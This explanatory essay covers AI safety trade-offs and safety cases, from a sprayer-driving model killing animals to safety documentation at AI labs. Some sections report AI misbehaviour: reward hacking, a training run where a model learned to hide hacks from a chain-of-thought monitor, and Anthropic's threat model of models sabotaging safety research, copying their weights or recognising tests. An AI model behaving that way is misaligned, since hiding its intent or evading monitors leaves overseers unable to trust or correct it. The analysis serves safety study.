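A sentence in the instructions can evidently be a powerful safeguard, but a fragile one. Those instructions also contained four points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals. Removing those points lowered Sonnet 5's rate to about 3% and Gemini's to about 4%. A real sprayer would have pages of such operating instructions. The maker should therefore use separate software to stop the machine for any detected animal, rather than leave the choice to the language model. Stopping need not reduce the harvest much, since the model that killed the fewest animals also brought in the most corn.

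All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models partly treat farm animals as valuable property.

Harm through advice and bookings needs different tests. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026), an agent books an outing for a customer who never mentions animal welfare. An agent choosing at random would avoid options that exploit animals 65% of the time on average. Ten models did so between 19% and 64.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did best. When the instructions described a travel company that cares about animals, these rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The low rates are partly due to the test's design. The harmful option, such as a bullfight for someone who wants a traditional spectacle, is always the closest match to the customer's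 request, so an agent that books it is in one sense doing its job well.

Inspect Evals' *ANIMA* grades written answers on 13 points, such as whether a model notices harm to animals that the user didn't mention. Four models scored between 0.64 and 0.78 overall, and none got above 0.34 for citing scientific evidence about what animals can feel. (The documentation contradicts itself on whether 1 is a pass or a failure, but its other remarks make sense only if higher is better.)

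In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that the researchers considered discriminatory towards animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. Many people would also see nothing wrong with the jacket, so the share labelled morally wrong measures agreement with a contested moral view more than safety.

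The models' rankings also differ between tests. Of the four models that took both the tractor and the travel tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at booking trips and worst at driving. The sprayer's maker can't rely on a good score from a different task and has to test the model at the controls of the sprayer.

### What the law protects

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, protects people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property. It also protects the environment "where applicable", with specific requirements for machines that apply pesticides. Manufacturers must assess the risk of unintended exposure and design these machines to prevent drift, so nearby streams are well covered. A cow in the sprayer's path is covered as a domestic animal. A fawn poisoned by drifting spray arguably counts as part of the environment, but a fawn run over by the sprayer fits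 neither category.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". This requirement doesn't mention animals, though a lawyer could argue that it covers the environment, since the Act's opening article lists environmental protection alongside fundamental rights. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment. The deaths of thousands of fish would probably qualify, and the poisoning of a herd of cattle might qualify as harm to property, but the death of one wild fawn almost certainly would not.

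Developers of general-purpose models must also document their model's known or estimated energy consumption. This requirement is listed with information about how the developer built the model, so it most naturally covers the energy used for training and not for answering prompts afterwards. The Act does not limit energy use for either.

| Text | Animals | Environment | A fawn under a wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
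| Machinery Regulation | Domestic animals | Mainly exposure to pesticides | Not covered |
| AI Act, risk management | Not named | Arguable | Not covered |
| AI Act, serious incidents | Only as property | Serious harm | Almost certainly not covered |
| Code of practice | "Non-human welfare" | Named | At most an example of a wider risk |

The European code of practice lists animal welfare among its examples of other risks to consider, and the developer decides whether to take it further. It is not one of the four risks, such as help with biological weapons, that every developer who signs the code must assess. The travel benchmark paper therefore overstates the code's position when it says that the code identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk.

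Other laws may still protect wild animals. Germany's Animal Welfare Act, for instance, makes it a crime to kill any vertebrate without reasonable cause, and wind farm operators risk prosecution if their turbines kill protected birds.

### For their own sake, or as property and nature

These gaps stem from a disagreement about why an animal's death matters. If animals matter as property, the cow is worth its market price and the fawn is worth nothing, or whatever a hunter would pay. If they matter as part of nature, the designer should protect populations, so losing a few fawns of a common species is acceptable but crushing a rare bird's nest is serious. Jotautaitė and colleagues hold that, on most plausible views, animals have moral worth of their own. On that basis, each fawn counts, whether or not anyone owns it and however common its species is.

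Supporters of the last view must decide which animals count for their own sake. A sprayer that carries insecticide exists to kill insects, so if insects count, the maker has to justify the product itself and not only its side effects. Most people who care about fawns would draw the line before insects, and the justification should say where the maker has drawn it.

The choice affects what the maker builds. The Czech fields held about one fawn per 5.4 hectares, and the drone and camera cost about $21,000. If neighbouring farms shared one drone to search 2,500 hectares over its lifetime, they would find about 460 fawns, at $46 each before labour. That is cheap for a mower, which cuts the whole field. But a sprayer with a 24-metre boom and two wheel tracks, each 40 centimetres wide, rolls over only a thirtieth of the ground, so saving one fawn from its wheels would cost nearly $1,400.

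Someone who values animals only as property would not pay either price, while someone who values each fawn for its own sake might pay the $1,400. That person should first look for something cheaper, such as a heat camera that watches only the two strips in front of the wheels. Cameras on mowers detected animals reliably in trials, but farmers disliked having to keep stopping to move the animals. The sprayer would rarely have to stop, because few fawns lie in the wheel tracks. The camera would not protect fawns lying under the boom, so the maker would also have to find out what the pesticide does to them.

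## What if a safeguard against one harm makes another worse?

A heat camera that stops the sprayer when it detects a fawn also makes the machine easier to sabotage, because anyone could halt it by leaving a hot-water bottle in front of a wheel. Driverless cars and general-purpose models have the same kind of problem, sometimes on a much larger scale.

### Stops that block the road

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of driverless cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. At least one city official said that the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

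Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power outage. But a car sometimes requests confirmation when it is uncertain whether to proceed, and so many cars did this at once that the responses were delayed. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

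Such a queue can build up quickly. Suppose ten staff can each answer two requests a minute, and an outage raises requests from 10 a minute to 25. The backlog then grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, this is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent, because some cars may have to move before others can.

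Waymo paused its service during the outage. It then began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively". This should keep the streets clearer, but presumably with fewer human checks at those junctions. Waymo gives no estimate of how the change affects crash risk, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off.

The outage was not an attack, but an attacker could exploit the same dependence on outside help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis in an earthquake, flood or fire. If cars stop whenever they lose contact, anyone who can jam the network can stop the fleet, but if they keep going, the operator can't stop one that someone has hijacked. Stopping a single car takes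 no technical skill, as protesters in San Francisco showed in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars.

### Filters that hinder defenders

Requests about hacking can be as ambiguous as those about virology, since a company checking its own web server for flaws may ask exactly what an intruder would. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that would enable "clear cyber abuse" while remaining helpful for defence and education, according to Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). This doesn't settle how the models should handle ambiguous requests.

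One response is a trusted-access scheme, in which the developer checks people's identities before giving them help that it withholds from the public. OpenAI used this approach to test Aardvark, a tool for finding security gaps in software. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that developers had to apply for access and the tool had already found critical vulnerabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program.

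These schemes reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Suppose 10,000 people want help with hacking tasks, and 10 are criminals while the rest are defenders. A scheme that admits 80% of the defenders and 10% of the criminals would let in 7,992 defenders and one criminal, and turn away 1,998 defenders. Whether that is a good result depends on how much damage one criminal could do and how many flaws the excluded defenders would have fixed. Those excluded may include volunteers who maintain widely used free software but have no employer to vouch for them. An intruder can also take over an approved account, as the Binance attackers did with a tool meant for employees.

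A decent argument for giving more people access is that if criminals will soon have a similar model anyway, refusing a defender prevents less harm. OpenAI predicts in its cybersecurity action plan that advanced hacking ability won't stay with a few American labs for long. But the argument depends on timing. Defenders need to fix their software before criminals catch up, and opening access too early helps both groups.

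### The cost of watching

OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors (running models to produce output). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that this percentage applies only to monitored inference, not to all of the company's computing. The overhead also varies a lot between tasks. If monitored inference made up 40% of a company's computing, a 20% overhead would add 8% to the total. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), but the extra computing still uses electricity.

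The money pays for several stages of checking. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

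Starting with an inexpensive check keeps the cost of monitoring down, as it does with Anthropic's classifiers. Monitoring everything with a model about as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of inference, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Better design can therefore reduce the tradeoff between safety and energy use.

Privacy is harder to deal with. OpenAI's new system mainly covers its own training runs and tests, so it should reveal little about customers. Monitoring customers' conversations is much more intrusive, and the stored records are worth stealing. A developer can limit the damage by deleting records after, say, 30 days, but this also deletes evidence it may need later. Anthropic could check what its contractors had done during the eleven months without classifiers only because it still had everything they had typed. A 30-day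 limit would have deleted about ten months of those records.

### Safeguards that destroy evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that this can work far better than looking only at a model's actions and answers, and that the weaker GPT-4o could effectively monitor OpenAI's o3-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that penalising a model during training when the monitor flags "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and teaches the model to hide its intent.

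Google later saw this happen by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacks, which are solutions that score well without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

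Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would fall only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This was one small run, and the 26% figure comes from indirect signs of cheating. Still, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run that Google did after hiding the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

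A developer can avoid this problem by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but this leaves some visibly bad reasoning uncorrected. That tradeoff seems worthwhile as long as a monitor depends on the reasoning. OpenAI's August changes include more monitoring and improved reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the written reasoning is part of those reward models' input. A reviewer should ask, because if it is, the training could weaken the monitoring.

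### Looking for conflicts early

Safety engineers and security engineers have often worked separately, each with their own list of dangers. In 2015, Siwar Kriaa and colleagues surveyed methods for combining the two kinds of analysis in industrial control systems. They distinguish cases where safety and security support each other, depend on each other, conflict, or are independent.

Reinforced cockpit doors keep hijackers out, but they can also stop the crew from reaching a pilot who means to crash the plane. Airlines installed them after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

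William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed extending STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to security, so that one team starts from the losses to avoid and then considers both faults and attackers. Such a team would see that a password on the sprayer's stop button keeps out vandals but also prevents a worker who doesn't know it from stopping the machine. The maker could let anyone stop one sprayer by pressing a button on its side, and require a login to restart it or to send a command to the whole fleet.

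The argument for joint analysis is stronger than the evidence for it. When Christoph Schmittner and colleagues applied the security version of STPA to a hybrid car's battery management system, they found several limitations in the method and had to modify it. Much of the other published support consists of worked examples, which can show that a method finds conflicts but not that it finds more conflicts than two separate teams who talk to each other would.

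### Choosing between four sprayers

Once the maker knows the conflicts, it can compare whole designs instead of single safeguards. The table gives invented estimates for a fleet of 1,000 sprayers. The figure for people is the yearly chance of death for the most exposed worker. The security column shows the number of machines one intruder could halt at once, and the misuse column shows the number of harmful orders that get through in 100 red-team attempts.

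| Design | People | Animals (fawns killed per year) | Environment (streams polluted per year) | Security | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: camera only, remote start | 1 in 5,000 | 900 | 5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Remote: camera and laser scanner, remote start | 1 in 20,000 | 800 | 5 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Local: camera and laser scanner, start only in the field | 1 in 20,000 | 800 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Assisted: like Local, plus a heat camera and a distant person who checks doubtful images | 1 in 25,000 | 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 10 |

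The maker first discards any design that breaks a fixed limit. For example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on any worker's yearly risk would rule out Basic, however cheap it is. If every design fails, the maker has to redesign the machine or not sell it.

Next, it discards any design that is no better than another on any count and worse on at least one. This rules out Remote, because Local does equally well on people and animals and better on everything else. The result depends on which columns the table includes. If it had a column for convenience, Remote would stay in, because farmers like starting a machine from home.

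That leaves Local and Assisted. Assisted would save 600 fawns a year and, with one exposed worker per machine, about one human life per century. But it would also let an intruder halt the whole fleet, perhaps in the week when the crop most needs spraying. No calculation can settle how many fawns would justify that risk. Someone who values each fawn for its own sake would probably choose Assisted, while someone who values animals only as property would probably choose Local. The justification should state which view the maker took and who made the decision.

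Before arguing about values, the maker should look for a fifth design. It could keep the heat camera and stop the sprayer at every doubtful image until somebody in the field restarts it. Farmers would lose time to false alarms, but the machine would no longer need the distant person or the network connection.

### Turning the table into one number

Weighted scoring reduces the remaining choice to a sum. For each type of harm, the maker scores each design from 10 (no harm) to 0 (a chosen worst case). The worst cases here are the fixed limit for people, 1,000 fawns, 10 streams, 1,000 halted machines and 100 harmful orders. In column order, Local scores 5, 2, 6, 10 and 9, and Assisted scores 6, 8, 6, 0 and 9.

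With a weight of 40% for people and 15% for each of the others, Local scores 6.05 and Assisted scores 5.85. If the maker moves five percentage points from security to animals, Assisted scores 6.25 and Local scores 5.65. Few readers would object to either set of weights, so a maker who already prefers one design can find plausible weights that favour it.

The maker can also change which design ranks first without changing the weights. If it keeps the second set of weights but defines a score of 0 as 3,000 dead fawns instead of 1,000, the gap between the designs' animal scores shrinks from six points to two, and Local ranks first again.

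A more serious objection is that a gain in one column can offset a loss in any other. Suppose the maker counts fuel under the environment, and a lighter but weaker braking system saves enough to raise that score by three points and lowers the score for people by one. At the original weights, the gain adds 0.45 to the total and the loss subtracts only 0.40, so the change looks like an improvement. Yet one point for people is an extra death per century across 1,000 workers. The fixed limit wouldn't prevent this, because the workers' risk would still be below it.

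Defenders of scoring can reply that every choice involves such trade-offs, and that a maker who refuses to write down weights still makes them, but where others can't see them. This reply is right, as it was when applied to valuing lives in cost-benefit tests. Forbidding all trade-offs would also be absurd, since the maker would then have to accept any number of dead fawns to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk to a worker.

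But the reply is a better argument for publishing the weights than for trusting the total. The maker should settle the scales and weights before it sees the scores, preferably with people who will work near the machine. It should also phrase the weights as concrete questions, such as how much fuel would justify one more death per century, because hardly anyone can say what "15% for the environment" means.

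The maker can then report which weights would change the answer. On the original scales, Local wins whenever

10*w*ₛ > *w*ₚ + 6*w*ₐ,

where *w*ₛ, *w*ₚ and *w*ₐ are the weights for security, people and animals. A farmhand who thinks the maker has undervalued people can put in a different number and see whether the choice changes.

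## How is the choice of safeguards written down?

A farmhand who disagrees with the maker's weights can use different ones only if the maker has recorded the scales, scores and estimates behind them. In practice, this material is spread across several documents. A reviewer must be able to trace a general claim, such as "workers are safe near this machine", to the trial or calculation that supports it.

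### The register, the files and the case

The hazard register is the maker's working list of hazards. The maker starts it during the hazard analysis and keeps it up to date for as long as any sprayer is in use. Here is an invented entry for the worker who kneels to tie a bootlace after the machine has stopped:

| Field | Entry H-14 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Sprayer moves off while a worker is out of view in front of the boom |
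| Found by | STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) of the stop command |
| Safeguard | After a stop, the sprayer stays still until someone presses a release button on the machine |
| Rejected options | R-9, timed restart; R-10, low camera under the boom |
| Evidence | Test reports T-31, T-32 and T-33 |
| Residual risk | Someone presses the button without checking |
| Owner and status | Head of controls; fitted, last checked November 3 |

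The date matters because a safeguard can be "fitted" without working. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms, which a bare list of deployed safeguards would not have shown.

The maker keeps a separate record of why it rejected other measures and what would change its mind. Suppose it rejected an automatic restart after ten seconds with nobody in view, because a worker can stay down, out of view, for longer than that. Three years later, a new engineer without the record may propose the same restart as an easy way to save farmers time. The maker rejected the low camera because mud covered the lens within an hour, so it should reconsider if a lens that stays clean becomes available.

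A test report should give the software version, the conditions, and the definition of failure that the engineers chose before they started. It also has to include every trial, because 300 successes are much weaker evidence if the engineers ran 340 trials and discarded 40 as invalid.

The EU technical file collects much of this for the authorities. For high-risk systems, Annex IV of the AI Act requires a description of the system, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the risk management system, and signed and dated test reports. Providers must also describe any trade-offs they made in the technical solutions they adopted to comply with the Act, which comes close to requiring a record of rejected alternatives. They must keep the file for ten years after putting the system on the market. An official can check the file against Annex IV for missing items, but a complete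 file may still lack an overall argument that the system is safe enough.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models usually have a framework that sets out how they assess and limit severe risks, and a report that applies it to a particular model. OpenAI has two frameworks. According to OpenAI (2026), its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, while the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European code of practice. The newer framework covers released models and some internal uses, where the concern is that a model might get round the company's oversight.

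The safety case sets out the overall argument and cites register entries and test reports by number instead of copying them. When a software update changes how the sprayer restarts, an engineer can look up H-14, find the tests that are now out of date, and see which claims depended on them.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

Safety cases developed in Britain, where regulators often set a goal and leave companies to argue that they have met it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique from the University of York, reports that Britain formally introduced them for the nuclear industry in 1965. In 1988, an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and regulations made in 1992 required a safety case for every British offshore installation. The practice has since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine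 learning. Researchers began adapting it to the most capable AI models in 2024, the year the UK AI Security Institute made it a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included it in their safety frameworks. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that the approach can help show decision-makers whether a model is safe, but leaves open many questions about method.

### Claim, argument and evidence

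A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the sprayer stops before it reaches the worker". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

People often leave out the argument because the connection between the evidence and the claim seems obvious to them. If the maker cites 300 clean trials to support its claim that its sprayer doesn't hit workers, it still has to explain why the trials resemble real farms. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in a published template for AI models, which gives evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

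Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A table also works for a small fragment. This one covers hazard H-14, and all its details are invented:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Main claim | After detecting a worker and braking, the sprayer does not hit that worker |
| Scope | Mapped fields, in daylight, with crops up to 1 metre high |
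| Argument | The sprayer could hit the worker by stopping too late or by moving off too soon. Claim 1 rules out a late stop. Claims 2 and 3 rule out an early restart. |
| Claim 1 | The sprayer comes to rest before it reaches the worker |
| Evidence for claim 1 | 300 trials with a moving dummy and no contact (T-31) |
| Claim 2 | The sprayer then stays still until someone presses the release button |
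| Evidence for claim 2 | A review of the circuit, and tests in which engineers disabled each component in turn (T-32) |
| Claim 3 | Nobody presses the button while the worker is still in front |
| Evidence for claim 3 | 60 releases on working farms, each after a proper check (T-33) |
| Assumptions | The brakes are in good repair, the ground is no steeper than in the trials, and people check just as carefully when nobody is watching |
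| Doubt that would defeat the case | The button is at the left end of a 24-metre boom, and someone standing there may not see a person kneeling at the right end |
| Triggers for review | A change to the brakes or restart software, a taller crop, a restart with someone in front of the boom, or more than five false stops a day |

Setting out the case this way shows where it is weak. With no failures in 300 trials, the maker can be 95% confident that the sprayer stops too late less than 1% of the time. For claim 3, the 60 releases can only show that the failure rate is below about 5%, and that claim also depends on people. The last trigger is included because workers who have to release the machine all day will probably stop looking before they do so.

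The doubt about the boom is more serious than a shortage of trials, because every test report could be accurate and the sprayer could still run over someone at the far end. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because if it is right, the argument no longer supports the claim. Watching another 60 releases wouldn't help if nobody happened to kneel at the far end during them. The maker could instead fit a second button at the right end and require a press on both, so that someone has to walk the length of the boom. It would then have to rewrite claim 2, repeat the circuit tests and look for new doubts, such as whether two workers might press one button each while neither checks the middle.

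The assumptions need checking too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes tests that the company had thought were offline but that had internet access.

### Confidence in a chain of claims

Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims, all of which have to be true, and the maker is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all ten are true should be

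0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or about 60%.

If the claims may not be independent, the maker can find the minimum confidence that all the claims are true by adding up each claim's chance of being false. For ten claims at 95% confidence each, these chances add up to 10 × 5% = 50%, so the overall confidence is at least 50%. It is exactly 50% if no two claims are ever false together, and it rises to 95% if the claims are always all true or all false together.

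Shared causes of failure weaken layered safeguards. A chain of claims, however, fails if any one of them is false, so for a given level of doubt about each claim, the chain is more likely to hold if the claims tend to be false together.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put such numbers on a case for an AI model. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby describe. The main claim was that releasing the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It rested on two other claims: that the model would not help people carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it posed no risk of novel cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, because it depends on what the model can't do rather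 than on safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the case with seven components and asked how sure they would need to be of each to reach 95% overall. Both multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts gave an answer of 99.3%:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952 and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951.

They think that level would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future. The whole case also has many more components than the fragment. An expert who is right 99.3% of the time makes 7 mistakes in 1,000 judgements, while one who is right 98% of the time makes 20. Telling these experts apart would take a record of hundreds of similar judgements about advanced AI, which nobody has.

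A developer can be more confident in a weaker claim. The sprayer's 300 trials justify 95% confidence that it stops too late less than 1% of the time, but much less confidence that it never stops too late. The confidence and the claimed failure rate are easy to mix up because both are probabilities. Barrett and colleagues compare the confidence to a weather forecaster's track record and the failure rate to the forecast itself.

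Supporting one claim with separate arguments can also help, but as with layered safeguards, the second argument may add nothing if both rest on the same mistaken assumption.

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the individual numbers with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They had language models play the experts so that other people could repeat the process and read the reasoning. That makes the estimates easier to check, but the models may share the same mistakes, and a repeatable estimate can still be inaccurate.

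In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that the methods can give implausible results. They wanted much more validation before anyone relied on such methods to approve a critical system.

Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying to estimate confidence, because the attempt can improve the case even if the final number is poor. It helps a developer decide which doubts to tackle first. They suggest ranking doubts by how much each would reduce overall confidence, whether it would break the logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. On that basis, the sprayer's maker should deal with the boom before it runs more braking trials. A single figure such as "87% confident" is much less useful than this ranking. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how rigorous the safety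 work must be for a given level of risk, but no such standard exists for the most capable AI models, so each developer has to decide for itself.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's 186-page assessment from August, contains one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. Its section on misalignment considers whether a model with access to an organisation's systems might deliberately tamper with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model could do this by sabotaging safety research, for instance, or by copying its own weights to computers outside the company. Anthropic's argument consists of eight numbered claims:

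| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low |
| 5 | Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
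| 6 | It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The list of threats is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

Covert capabilities are a model's abilities to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing it. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, so tests would probably reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

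*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through posted on the forum LessWrong, explains how the claims fit together. For the eight routes to harm that Anthropic considers, and leaving out deliberate engineering, the risk is a sum over three types of misalignment (known, pervasive and context-dependent):

risk = Σ *p* × *h* × *u*,

where *p* is the chance that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that remains after mitigation. Claims 2 to 6 supply most of the values. Claims 7 and 8 cover what the sum leaves out.

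The formula is correct by definition, but most of its values are words such as "low" and "very low". "Somewhat likely to be mitigated" could mean a 55% or a 75% chance of mitigation, which leaves a 45% or a 25% chance of no mitigation. The walk-through also contains no estimate of how much harm pervasive misalignment would do. If that harm could be enormous, the argument depends almost entirely on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely.

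Anthropic supports claim 3 with four sub-claims, which cover its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, the training of the current models, and its tests of them. According to Zvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. If models could hide misalignment well, seeing no misalignment in earlier models and in tests would mean little. Claim 1 is therefore a possible common cause of failure for much of the argument, so the four sub-claims may support claim 3 much less than independent arguments would. A reviewer should spend most of their time on claim 1.

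Part of claim 5 depends on four steps all holding. A misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause certain kinds of harm inside Anthropic, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then mitigate the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only 66% of the time.

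Anthropic lists four limitations of the argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first limitation casts doubt on claim 1.

Zvi complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in the report without changing its conclusions. That is mostly fair, but Anthropic did adjust its risk rating for the added uncertainty. Its claims implied that the risk from the covered routes was very low, and it rated the risk "low" instead. Because the ratings are words rather than numbers, a reader can't tell whether moving up one step is enough.

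Zvi also objects to claim 7. Anthropic listed eight routes to harm and then explained why each was under control, so the list is a poor guide to how well Anthropic would handle a route it hadn't thought of. The sprayer's hazard register has the same weakness.

The report includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Zvi notes that the review raises a concern about training models in ways that might make the tests less informative, so it wasn't empty praise. But if claim 1 is false, Anthropic can't trust Claude's review. Publishing critical reviews by people is more useful. Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial of this kind of report, with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

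### A dissenting report and a veto

Anthropic's argument mostly concerns models that it has already trained. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, gives guidelines for an earlier stage. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge as models become more capable.

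*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The training team writes a safety case that covers how it will train the model to behave well, contain it, and monitor it. Someone else then writes a dissenting report, identifying weaknesses in the case and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

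Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a bad run. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. They would stop the run 50% of the time by majority vote, but 87.5% of the time if any one of them could veto it. The advantage shrinks if all three read the same summary and trust the same tests. A reviewer who wants the model finished may also be slow to use a veto.

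The automatic pauses depend less on anyone having the courage to stop a run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run stops, much as a dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. This plan is like the review triggers in the sprayer's case, except that the runs stop during the review.

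A dissenting report is only useful if its author feels free to write it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI denies the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, but they could learn something from the dissenting reports if OpenAI published them. A long series of reports that never led to a delay or a change would be a bad sign.

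### Bias, borrowed methods and thin evidence

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved in the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. They missed the fire hazard that the case should have revealed.

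The same review also contains a reply to Leveson. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss, so he wanted safety cases improved, not abolished. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to change what their writers looked for. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases and rejected them.

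Making somebody responsible for attacking the argument seems better than a new name, which was unlikely to help much. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, and OpenAI's dissenting report follows the same idea. This should reduce the bias, as long as the challengers have enough time and access to do more than comment on the text.

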